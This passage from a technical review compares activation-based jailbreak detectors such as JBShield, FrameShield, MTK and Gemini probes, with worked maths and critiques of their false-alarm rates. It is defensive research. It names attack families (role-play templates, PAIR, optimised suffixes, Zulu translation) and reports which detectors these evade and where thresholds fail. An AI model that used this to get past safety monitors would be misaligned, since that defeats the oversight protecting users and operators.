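The framing detector wrongly flags a novelist's harmless request. The harm detector avoids that mistake but can't distinguish a jailbreak from a plain harmful request. This may not matter to a company that wants to block both, but it matters to one that wants to identify who is attacking its model. The combined detector flags only the jailbreak, so the model itself must refuse the plain harmful request.

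Because real signals are imperfect, a detector that requires both raises fewer false alarms than either signal alone but misses more attacks. Suppose each signal is active in 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent. The combined detector then flags only 1% of harmless prompts, but it catches 81% of attacks instead of 90%. An attacker can also evade it by suppressing only one signal. Most successful persuasion attacks on Llama 2 made Zhao and colleagues' harm score negative, so a combined detector that used this score would miss them.

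The novelist also benefits less from the combined detector than a 1% false-positive rate suggests. If the framing signal is active in nearly every request for fiction, the detector flags a novelist about as often as the harm signal misfires, so its false-positive rate on fiction would be close to 10%.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of false alarm. It distinguishes ordinary harmless prompts from "pseudo-malicious" ones, which contain alarming words but have no harmful goal. One example is "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", which asks about a fictional character but doesn't use a fictional framing. A detector could therefore handle this question correctly and still flag a novelist's harmless request because it is framed as fiction.

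### How JBShield combines two signals

JBShield uses one direction for toxic content and another for jailbreaks. To find the toxic direction, Zhang and colleagues pair harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtract their activations at the last token, and use singular value decomposition to extract the main direction of the differences. They find the jailbreak direction the same way, pairing jailbreaks with plain harmful prompts. For each direction, they use the layer where the two groups of prompts are least similar.

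The detector then compares a new prompt with the average harmless prompt and the average plain harmful prompt:

$$s_t = \cos(x - \mu_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(x - \mu_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j)$$

Here $v_t$ is the toxic direction, $v_j$ is the jailbreak direction, and each comparison uses activations from its own layer. JBShield classifies the prompt as a jailbreak if both scores reach their thresholds. Each threshold is chosen to maximize the detection rate minus the false-positive rate on the calibration prompts.

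Suppose the average harmless prompt is at (1, 1), the average harmful prompt is at (5, 1), the toxic direction is (1, 0) and the jailbreak direction is (0, 1). An attack at (4, 4) differs from the average harmless prompt by (3, 3), so its toxic score is 0.71. It differs from the average harmful prompt by (−1, 3), so its jailbreak score is 0.95. A harmless story at (1, 4) has a toxic score of 0 and a jailbreak score of 0.6. With both thresholds at 0.5, JBShield flags the attack and passes the story.

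The scores depend only on the direction of the difference, not its size, so a prompt that moves slightly from the harmless average towards the harmful one can score as high as one that moves much further.

JBShield needs little data: Zhang and colleagues calibrated it with 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks of the kind they wanted to detect. More data didn't always help. In Mistral 7B, the reported accuracy on jailbreaks collected from the internet fell from 0.90 with 10 prompts of each type to 0.81 with 50.

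JBShield has a separate jailbreak direction for each attack because its calibration changes with the attack. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to find the words associated with each direction. In Mistral, the direction for AutoDAN, which uses role-play templates in this study, was associated with "character", "persona" and "imagined". The direction for PAIR was associated with "yes" and "sure", and the one for the Base64 encoding with "decode". This supports the idea that different jailbreak families leave different traces in a model. But in Llama 3, the AutoDAN direction was associated with words such as "here" and "as", so the role-play label doesn't fit this direction in every model.

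### JBShield's results

The researchers tested JBShield on nine attacks and five models: Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They report an average accuracy of 0.95 and an average F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

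In the JBShield paper, "accuracy" seems to mean the detection rate. Some of the older detectors tested there have an accuracy of zero on several attacks, but in a test where half the prompts are harmless, even a detector that flagged nothing would have an ordinary accuracy of 0.5. If so, JBShield caught 97% to 99% of AutoDAN prompts and 77% to 98% of PAIR prompts, depending on the model.

A detector with a high detection rate can still raise many false alarms. For Puzzler, an attack that gives indirect clues about the request, JBShield has an accuracy of 1.00 on Vicuna 13B but an F1 score of 0.75. If it caught every attack, its precision was 0.6, so 40% of the prompts it flagged were harmless.

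JBShield also transfers fairly well between attacks. In Mistral, a detector calibrated on one attack usually scored above 0.84 in accuracy and 0.86 in F1 on another. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that the activation shifts from different jailbreaks overlap. Puzzler was again the exception, with F1 below 0.2, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a higher false-positive rate.

When JBShield flags a prompt, a second component strengthens the toxic direction in the model's activations and weakens the jailbreak direction. These edits reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The rate was 12% without the toxic edit and 13% without the jailbreak edit, so both directions seem to affect the model's behaviour.

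### Harmless requests inside jailbreak templates

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test close to the novelist's case. They took 850 AutoDAN jailbreaks and replaced the harmful content with harmless content. An ideal combined detector would pass all of these prompts, since the template should activate only the jailbreak signal. These are the results:

| Model | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
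|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 of 850 | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57 of 850 | 6.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 79 of 850 | 9.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 686 of 850 | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 692 of 850 | 81.4% |

The researchers say performance on Mistral and Vicuna 13B "slightly declined", which greatly understates the problem. In these two models, the toxic signal was active for about four fifths of the harmless prompts, so the combined rule gave those prompts hardly any protection. The template may have activated the signal, because the direction comes from plain prompts and the calibration doesn't correct for role-play.

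The results for the Llama models are much more encouraging, because a combined detector can sometimes recognise a harmless goal inside a suspicious template. But AutoDAN templates are written to jailbreak a model, and an ordinary request for a story may activate either signal less than these templates do.

JBShield did better on harmless prompts with alarming words, with a false-positive rate that averaged 2% on a difficult part of OR-Bench and reached a maximum of 6% in Mistral. These rates are far below the 81% above, so testing on alarming words can't replace testing on role-play. A plainly worded question may activate the toxic signal without the jailbreak signal, but a role-play prompt is likely to activate the jailbreak signal even when it is harmless.

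### GoalFrameBench: changing the goal or the framing

Farzam and colleagues study attacks that keep a harmful goal and change its framing. They borrow a model from research on how the presentation of an issue affects people's opinions. A language model, they propose, weighs the benefits of a task, $r$, against its penalties, $b$, and the framing $F$ sets the weights $\omega(F)$:

$$\text{comply if } \; \omega(F)^{\top}(r - b) > U$$

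Suppose a request scores 3 for usefulness and −4 for harm, and the threshold $U$ is 0. With equal weights of 1, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If a fictional framing halves the weight on harm, the total rises to 1 and the model complies, although the goal is the same. Farzam and colleagues use this as motivation and don't estimate the weights in a real model.

GoalFrameBench is a collection of prompts designed to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. It starts from PAIR jailbreaks and harmless requests from JailbreakBench. The language model GPT-4.1 rewrote each prompt in two ways, either keeping the goal and changing the framing or keeping the framing and changing the goal. For example, a request for help with cheating in online exams appears both as research for a film script and as part of a cyberpunk story. In another pair, the same worried friend of a "trusted advisor" wants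 help with university admissions in one prompt and with disabling antivirus software in the other.

The collection has 6,269 prompts, including the plain version of each goal. They form 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 pairs that share a framing. These pairs are a more direct way to study framing than most of the contrasts in earlier sections, because framing varies separately from harm.

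The rewriting didn't always preserve the original request, though. One harmless goal is to describe how cults have indoctrinated people. For the novelist version, GPT-4.1 wrote a prompt requesting step-by-step strategies and psychological techniques that recruiters use to erode a person's boundaries. The collection labels this prompt as benign, but the request has changed so much that flagging it would arguably not be a mistake.

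### ReDAct: splitting an activation in two

ReDAct is a small network that turns one activation into a goal vector $v_g$ and a framing vector $v_f$. Farzam and colleagues trained it on the pairs from GoalFrameBench without changing the language model itself. The training minimises a weighted sum of a contrastive loss $C$, an orthogonality loss $O$ and a reconstruction loss $R$:

$$C + 0.5\,O + R$$

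Orthogonality has half the weight of the other two.

The contrastive loss gives prompts with the same goal similar goal vectors, and prompts with different goals dissimilar ones. For a prompt with goal vector $v$ and a partner $v^{+}$ that shares its goal, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(v^{\top}v^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(v^{\top}v^{+}/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(v^{\top}v_j/\tau)}$$

where the $v_j$ come from prompts with other goals and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to small differences. With $\tau = 0.1$, an inner product of 0.9 with the partner and 0.7 with a single other prompt gives a loss of about 0.13. If both are 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69, because the goal vector no longer identifies the partner. A matching term does the same for framing.

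The orthogonality loss is the average of $(v_g^{\top} v_f)^2$, which is zero when the two vectors are perpendicular, so it discourages ReDAct from encoding the same information in both. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the original activation and a version rebuilt from the two vectors. It keeps ReDAct from meeting its other training objectives by discarding most of the information in the activation.

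Farzam and colleagues call the remaining overlap between the vectors "leakage" and don't try to reduce it to zero. They argue that reducing it too far would worsen the other losses and could remove interactions between goal and framing that help with detection. Some goals also don't fit some framings, so a realistic framing always carries a little information about the goal.

These are sensible reasons to tolerate some overlap, but the orthogonality loss is a poor measure of shared information. Suppose $h$ is how harmful the goal is, and ReDAct produces a goal vector $(h, 0)$ and a framing vector $(0, h)$. The vectors are perpendicular, so the loss is zero, yet each reveals exactly how harmful the goal is. The researchers therefore also used a classifier that penalises ReDAct for putting information about one factor in the other's vector. Assuming unlimited data, their theory guarantees that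 each vector will identify its own factor, but not that the framing vector will exclude information about the goal.

The paper checks the separation between goal and framing with $\eta^2$, the share of a vector's variation that a set of labels explains. Across eight models, goal labels explained 26% to 44% of the variation in goal vectors, and framing labels explained 22% to 29% of the variation in framing vectors. But goal labels also explained 18% to 26% of the variation in framing vectors, nearly as much as framing labels did. For Mistral, one table shows goal labels explaining slightly more of the variation in framing vectors than framing labels, while another shows clearly better separation.

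Some of this apparent leakage may be due to chance. The researchers added 983 plain prompts, one for each goal. If those goals are all different, randomly sorting the whole collection into 983 groups would explain about 16% of the variation. The published values therefore don't show how much information the framing vectors contain about the goal.

### FrameShield: flagging unusual framing

FrameShield uses only the framing vectors. It takes about 1,200 harmless prompts from GoalFrameBench, finds the directions in which their framing vectors vary, and rescales each direction so that its variance is 1. It then drops the largest directions, which together account for 80% of the original variance, and measures how far a new prompt is from the average in the remaining ones:

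$$s(x) = \sum_{i > r} z_i^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the rescaled distance along direction $i$, and $r$ is the number of directions dropped. The idea is that harmless framings vary a lot along a few directions, so an unusual value along the others is more suspicious.

Suppose harmless framings have standard deviations of 10, 2 and 1 along three directions. The first accounts for about 95% of the variance, so FrameShield excludes it. A new prompt differs from the average by (20, 2, 3). Dividing by the standard deviations gives distances of 2, 1 and 3, so the prompt's score is $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores expected for harmless prompts, which is about 6 for two remaining directions, so FrameShield flags the prompt.

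One version of FrameShield uses the model's last layer. Another uses whichever layer in the second half of the network best separates 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones. The table compares both with JBShield on GoalFrameBench, with accuracy before the slash and F1 after it. The last two columns are from a test on unseen categories of goal:

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, chosen layer | Last layer, unseen goals | Chosen layer, unseen goals |
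|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.64 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.59 / 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.69 |
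| Qwen 2 0.5B | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.72 |

With a chosen layer, FrameShield was more accurate than JBShield on all eight models, although its F1 score was lower on Llama 3 and Mistral. FrameShield also had an advantage, because ReDAct and the set of harmless framings came from the same collection as the test prompts.

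If half the test prompts were attacks, we can roughly estimate false-positive rates from these scores. In Llama 2, the last-layer version of FrameShield had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70, so it would have caught about 98% of attacks and flagged about 82% of harmless prompts, although its threshold was supposed to flag only 5% of harmless prompts. The same calculation gives JBShield false-positive rates of roughly 25% in Llama 3 and 40% to 50% in the other models. The chosen-layer version of FrameShield does much better, with estimates between almost zero and about 25%.

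### The comparison on the original PAIR prompts

Farzam and colleagues also compared the detectors on the PAIR prompts from which they had built GoalFrameBench. The last-layer version of FrameShield was more accurate than JBShield in Llama 3 (0.96 against 0.77) and Vicuna 7B (0.97 against 0.91). But its F1 score was higher than JBShield's in only one of the eight models, Qwen 2 0.5B (0.92 against 0.85). In Mistral, its F1 score was 0.64, against 0.88 for JBShield.

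Some of the comparison figures may also come from the wrong test. The numbers for older detectors match those Zhang and colleagues published for PAIR, but the JBShield numbers for Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna 13B match their results from a separate test on jailbreaks collected from the internet. This matters most for Vicuna 13B, where Zhang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.98 for JBShield on PAIR. The comparison instead lists 0.79 for JBShield, which is lower than FrameShield's 0.89.

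### Whether FrameShield really detects framing

Farzam and colleagues made many of their harmless prompts by putting a harmless goal into a jailbreak's framing. If FrameShield relied on framing alone, it would give the harmful and harmless versions the same answer, so its accuracy on these pairs would be 50%. Its accuracy on the whole collection was 94% in Qwen 2.5.

GPT-4.1 may have changed the framing whenever it changed the goal, or the harmless test prompts may have included many plain ones. Another possibility is that the framing vectors contain information about harm, which would make FrameShield more useful to the novelist but closer to a combined detector than its name suggests. Training a probe to predict harm from the framing vectors of matched pairs would help settle this.

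Farzam and colleagues expect FrameShield to generalise to new goals automatically because it uses only framing. They built the set of harmless framings from some categories of goal, such as fraud, and tested FrameShield on others. Results for the last layer changed fairly little, and accuracy rose in four of the eight models. But the chosen-layer version dropped most in the models where it had worked best, from 0.94 to 0.65 in Qwen 2.5 and from 0.89 to 0.75 in Qwen 3. The framing vectors at those layers may also reflect the goals used to build the set, which would explain the drops, but so could differences in difficulty between the categories.

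Unseen framings would be a harder test for a framing detector than unseen goals. The harmful framings in GoalFrameBench all derive from PAIR prompts, and Farzam and colleagues don't report results for framings that differ substantially from these.

### Where goal and framing appear in the network

Farzam and colleagues trained a separate ReDAct network at each layer and used $\eta^2$ to see where each factor was strongest. They examined only the second half of the network this way, and found that goal and framing peaked at different layers. ReDAct also learned faster near the output than near the input.

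They suggest that the model processes goal and framing through distinct pathways. The different peaks are only weak evidence for this, since a peak may just reflect where ReDAct trained well. They themselves suspect that training difficulties led them to choose poor layers for Llama 3 and Mistral, and they describe the layer results as a starting point for further research.

### Whether the harmless prompts included fiction

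The false-positive rate depends on which harmless prompts a study uses. JBShield's main test used 850 prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. A few may ask for stories, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them separately. These are the sets that bear on role-play and fiction:

| Detector | Harmless prompts | Role-play, fiction or hypothetical questions | False-positive rate on them |
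|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Alpaca instructions | Not a separate group | Not reported |
| JBShield | Harmless content in AutoDAN templates | Role-play templates written for jailbreaks | 2.7% to 81.4% |
| JBShield | OR-Bench prompts with alarming words | Not a separate group | Not reported |
| FrameShield | Harmless goals from GoalFrameBench | Film scripts, novels and other scenarios | Not reported |

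GoalFrameBench includes harmless goals in fictional framings, so it already has much of what a better test would need. Farzam and colleagues could report the false-positive rate separately for film scripts, novels and hypothetical questions, at the same threshold they use for attacks. They would still need some ordinary requests from people who write fiction, because GPT-4.1 produced most of their examples by imitating jailbreaks, and a real novelist is less likely to add that the scene is "purely for fictional purposes".

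Even a good result on such a set might not hold in everyday use. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a different detector, set to flag 5% of curated harmless prompts, flagged at least 20% of real users' prompts in Llama 2. Deliberate evasion is also a problem for the combined rule. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports attacks that got past JBShield while its jailbreak signal remained active.

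## Do activation-based detectors hold up on new attacks and ordinary traffic?

Detectors that rely on a model's activations usually do worse on new attacks and ordinary traffic than on benchmarks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four, and none caught more than 42% of attacks on average with thresholds meant to flag only 1% of real users' harmless prompts. Companies have built probes with fewer false alarms, but the one Google DeepMind researchers selected in tests for Gemini still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as narratives.

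### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 attacks, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are right. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

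$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 8% to only 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a common target in research on jailbreak detectors, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct. These figures assume an attack rate of one in a thousand and would change greatly with a different rate.

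When few of a detector's alarms are correct, refusing every flagged prompt is a serious problem because nearly all of the refused users will have done nothing wrong. False alarms matter less if they only trigger a second, more careful check.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues ran their tests on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with attacks from twelve jailbreak families. One of the detectors is the logistic regression probe described at the start. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and HiddenDetect looks for refusal-related patterns in activations. The fourth detector, manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK), stores 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. At each layer, it sorts them by their distance from the new prompt and works out the average position of the $k$ nearest harmless ones:

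$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of malicious examples closer to the prompt than the $j$-th nearest harmless one. If $k$ is 3 and these numbers are 0, 1 and 2, the three nearest harmless examples rank 1st, 3rd and 5th in closeness to the prompt, so $r$ is 3. MTK flags a prompt if $r$ changes from layer to layer in a way that is unusual for harmless prompts.

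The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. In Llama 2, MTK flagged 23.6% of these prompts, almost five times the target.

The researchers also set thresholds on ToxicChat itself and tested them on other prompts from the same collection. The ranges below cover the four models:

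| Detector | Real users' harmless prompts flagged, with a 5% threshold from Dolly | Attacks detected, with a 5% threshold from ToxicChat | Attacks detected, with a 1% threshold from ToxicChat | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 55.4% to 74.2% | 12.5% to 36.9% | 0.912 to 0.962 |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 40.3% to 70.5% | 18.8% to 41.6% | 0.881 to 0.950 |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 35.0% to 69.7% | 17.8% to 22.0% | 0.786 to 0.947 |
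| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 8.5% to 52.9% | 0.8% to 26.8% | 0.591 to 0.930 |

The researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect, and they had to adapt GradSafe for every model except Llama 2, so the results are not a fair ranking of the detectors.

Chance explains only part of the excess false alarms. With 200 calibration prompts, a target false-alarm rate of 5% could easily become 9%, but most of the measured rates were higher than that. MTK also flagged fewer harmless prompts when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat. A more likely reason is that the calibration prompts came from Dolly, which also supplied 300 of the 800 harmless examples that MTK and the linear probe use for reference. New Dolly prompts resemble those examples, so they score lower than real users' prompts and the threshold ends up too low.

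The same problem appeared on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts. An automated system assigned WildChat's "harmless" labels, so some apparent false alarms could be real attacks. But removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak hardly changed the results.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3% and 5%, but on Llama 2 its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of its earlier success had therefore depended on a threshold that also flagged too many harmless prompts. JBShield and FrameShield may have a similar problem, since their thresholds also come from curated or synthetic prompts.

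### Missing a family despite a high AUROC

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch none of the attacks in a family. Suppose every attack in the family gets the same score, and 7% of harmless prompts score higher. The AUROC is 0.93, because an attack outscores a random harmless prompt 93% of the time. But a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts is above the attacks' score, so the detector misses every attack. With a threshold that flags 8%, it would catch them all.

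Something close to this happened with SAA, a family of suffix attacks. In Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%. The table shows MTK's AUROC and its detection rate at the 5% target for some of the families:

| Family | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA suffixes | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
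| Translation into Zulu | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| Jailbreaks from the internet | 0.981 / 96.3% | 0.982 / 93.8% | 0.985 / 93.8% | 0.936 / 72.5% |
| PAIR | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |

The AutoDAN row is the most relevant to role-play because Zhang and colleagues describe its prompts as role-play templates. MTK detected nearly all of these prompts in the two Llama models but only about one in nine in Mistral, although the AUROC was above 0.9 in all three. Detecting role-play prompts well in one model is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do so in another.

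The gaps are not specific to MTK. Of the 16 combinations of detector and model, 11 had at least one attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. Nine combinations still did when SAA was excluded, and Zulu translation was one of the missed families in eight of them. Some misses instead come from poor separation. The linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.586 on SAA in Llama 3, so no threshold would separate these attacks well from harmless prompts.

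The SAA prompts in the original release all contain the same request, so the researchers built a version with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% in Llama 2 and 0.7% in Llama 3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. A detector that measures how improbable each stretch of text is, without using the model's activations, did much better on the original SAA prompts. It caught all of them in three of the four models, even at the 1% target. It did much worse on attacks written in fluent language, so it would work better as an addition to the other detectors than as a replacement.

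The linear probe in Llama 3 had the highest average detection rate at the 1% false-positive target, 41.6%. In the service with 100,000 prompts, it would raise about 42 correct alarms and, if the false-positive rate were exactly 1%, 999 false ones. The measured false-positive rate was only 0.4%, but that is two of the 500 test prompts, too few to estimate such a small rate reliably.

These results measure how well the detectors find attack prompts, not how much harm they prevent. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on, so some of the missed attacks might not have produced anything dangerous.

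### Reference examples that help with one family and hurt another

One obvious remedy is to add examples of the missed family to MTK's reference set. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this for SAA by replacing 200 of the 800 malicious examples with prompts that had the same form as SAA attacks. As a control, they replaced the same number with ordinary malicious prompts. After each change, they reset the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts:

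| Model | SAA detected: original, control, SAA examples | Other families detected: original, control, SAA examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0%, 0.0%, 70.6% | 61.0%, 55.5%, 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2%, 0.2%, 100% | 78.5%, 78.9%, 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.8%, 35.7%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 41.7%, 9.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.1%, 0.9%, 100% | 56.3%, 55.9%, 49.2% |

In Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new SAA examples solved the SAA problem, but detection of the other eleven families fell by six or seven percentage points. The control had almost no effect, so the new examples probably caused both changes. In Llama 2, detection of the other families was about as poor in the control, so the SAA examples themselves may have done little harm.

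The worst result was on Mistral, where detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5% and detection of SAA also fell. MTK responds to unusual patterns among an example's neighbours rather than to how many of them are malicious, so adding examples of an attack can make that attack look more ordinary.

Even choosing a different random set of examples can change the results. In Mistral, the detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across random sets on the same test prompts. The published version of MTK uses a fixed random seed for each model. When Tehabsim and colleagues tried 50 seeds, the published seed had the best average AUROC in three models and the second best in Llama 2. They don't try to explain why, but results from a single seed are a poor guide to what a new user of the method should expect.

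### What the detectors respond to

Some of MTK's success at detecting SAA in Llama 2 came from formatting errors in its reference set. Three of the set's malicious examples contained such errors, and these examples were often close to SAA prompts. Across the random sets, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of errors, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Replacing the faulty examples with ordinary ones lowered the AUROC. This means the detector was partly matching one kind of odd text with another rather than detecting harm.

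*False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that probes for malicious prompts fail to generalise because they learn instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. A "how to" question is an instruction pattern, for example, and "bomb" could be a trigger word. If most malicious training prompts contain such cues and most harmless ones don't, a probe can classify them accurately without being able to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one that contains the same cues.

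The paper includes a prompt for having a language model reword an instruction while keeping its meaning and instructional form. This is useful for testing probes, because a probe that measures harm should give both versions similar scores. A large difference would mean that wording affects the score, provided the rewrite kept the meaning.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found a similar problem with harmless prompts in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They trained one linear probe on an early layer and another on a middle layer. The middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. The early-layer probe separated two sets of harmless prompts from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so its score must depend heavily on something other than harm, such as style or length. They set both probes to block 1% of a set of 805 general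 instructions, but this rate did not hold on other harmless prompts.

Attacks designed against a known detector can also defeat it. In this study, the middle-layer probe had a high AUROC but blocked none of the attacks.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, report a clear separation between jailbreaks and harmless prompts in eight models. They compressed each layer's activations into 20 features per prompt and trained a small classifier on them. The separation appeared in early layers, even in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or refuse. Since the signal in those models can't depend on learned refusal, the classifier may be detecting how jailbreaks are written. It could still help to catch familiar attacks, but this result gives no reason to expect it to catch attacks written differently.

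The study's test jailbreaks are also likely to be similar in style to its training jailbreaks, because both come from the same collection of jailbreaks found online. Kadali and Papalexakis took the test jailbreaks from that collection and the training jailbreaks from a smaller dataset that drew on it. They describe the test set as held out, but the styles are likely to be similar even if no prompt appears in both sets. Most of the jailbreaks in both sets are personas, role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, and neither set includes PAIR or optimised suffixes.

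They used this test set to evaluate a defence that skips the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training disabled, the defence stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting incoherent answers as stopped, and left 94 of 100 answers to harmless prompts intact. Most of the 22 failures were persona or role-play attacks. The researchers suggest that such prompts repeat their instructions so often that some of the effect survives, but these attacks also made up much of the test set, so they would probably account for most of the failures anyway.

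### Recognising a new source of attacks

A stricter test leaves out an entire attack method during training. Kirch and colleagues did this with probes that predict whether an attack will succeed, and accuracy often fell below chance. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a monitor can at least detect that a new method has appeared. They held out each of eleven methods in turn, including PAIR, optimised suffixes and human-written jailbreaks. They completed 330 tests across four models, two sets of harmful requests and five random seeds.

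Their monitor measures how far a prompt's activation is from the average for each known source, meaning an attack method used on a particular model. It then compares this distance with those of $n_k$ other prompts from the same source:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of prompts from source } k \text{ at least as far away as } x}{n_k + 1}$$

If 4 of 99 prompts are at least as far away, $p_k$ is 5/100, or 0.05. A low value means the prompt would be unusual for that source.

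One unusual prompt could be a coincidence, so the main version of the monitor, Persist-3, averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts for each known source and keeps the smallest average. It raises an alarm if this number stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. Suppose the averages are 3.0 for PAIR and 0.7 for optimised suffixes, and the threshold is 2.6. The smallest average is below the threshold because the prompts look like ordinary suffix attacks, so the monitor raises no alarm. If it didn't take the smallest average, it would raise an alarm on almost any known attack, since the attack would look unusual for all the other sources.

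The researchers tested streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to the unseen method halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches (95% interval 33.5% to 62.7%). An alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8% (95% interval 49.0% to 79.3%). Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. When a stream switched from one known method to another, Persist-3 raised a false alarm 0.6% of the time and the alternative 0.3%.

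The monitor's ability to notice a new method depended almost entirely on how much that method differed from the nearest known one (a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods). A new attack that resembles an old one is therefore hard to recognise as new. This matters mainly if the existing detector also misses the attack, which it may do even when the activations are similar.

Qian and colleagues also combined their monitors with two existing detectors, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, on Llama 2. MTK alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and the cumulative version raised it to 49.7%. Prompt Guard 2 alone blocked 30.4%, which rose to 37.4% with Persist-3 and 40.0% with the cumulative version. After an alarm, the monitor sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review, which affected a further 8% to 16% of prompts. The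 calculation assumes that the review stops every harmful answer.

All the prompts in these streams were attacks, so the false-alarm rates apply to known attacks and not to ordinary traffic. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, ten consecutive prompts will rarely include one. A company would first have to collect suspected attacks, and if it used one of the detectors above to do so, most of the prompts it collected would be harmless. The monitor would then compare mostly harmless prompts with known attacks, and it might flag a change in ordinary traffic as a new jailbreak method.

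### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes in a middle layer, so running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify the prompt.

The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores over the prompt. This fails when a short harmful request is hidden in a long text. Suppose ten tokens score 5 and the other 9,990 score −1. The average is −0.994, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful request. Taking the highest score instead gives 5, but a single misleading token in a long harmless prompt can then cause a false alarm.

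The probe that the researchers selected is a compromise. It first transforms each token's activation with a small network, then calculates a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens:

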